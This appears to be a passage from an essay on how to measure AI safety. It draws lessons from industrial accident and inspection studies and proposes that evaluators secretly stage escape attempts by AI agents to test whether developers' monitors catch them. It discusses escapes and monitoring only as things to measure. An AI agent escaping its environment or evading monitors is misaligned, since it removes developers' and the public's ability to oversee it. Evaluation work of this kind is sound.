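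Counting smaller failures instead may not show whether the risk of large ones is falling, because the two can have different causes. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that had cost anyone a day's work. The crew's success in preventing falls and crushed fingers was very weak evidence that the well would not blow out. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistakenly treated low injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI developer could similarly be wrong to infer that its agents are safe because its chatbot rarely gives offensive answers.

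Counts of near misses are also hard to interpret because better monitoring finds more of them. If a developer reports 12 escapes by AI agents this year and reported 4 last year, its agents may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have started looking properly. Outsiders can avoid this problem by staging the failures themselves. For example, if evaluators secretly attempt 50 escapes from a developer's test environment in March and the monitors catch 30, then catch 45 of 50 equally difficult attempts in September, the monitoring, which is one important safeguard, has clearly improved.

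The chemical and workplace studies are useful for AI mainly because of what they show about incentives. Companies that join to deflect criticism, assess their own compliance and face no penalty have little reason to change, whether they make solvents or AI models. The 9.5% effect found for Californian inspections shouldn't be used to predict how much inspections would reduce the chance of an AI disaster, because those inspectors were looking for hazards that their profession had understood for decades.

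AI researchers also lack the data that made the chemical studies possible. US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The state laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents could eventually provide similar data if officials collect the reports in a common format and let independent researchers use them.

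There are too few frontier developers to randomly divide into two groups, but each runs many projects. An evaluator with good access could list 40 internal projects that use AI agents and choose 20 at random for an unannounced inspection. Three months later, the evaluator could stage the same escapes in all 40. If the monitors caught 80% of the escapes in the inspected projects and 60% in the others, the developer would have good evidence that inspections help monitors catch the kinds of failure its evaluators know how to stage.
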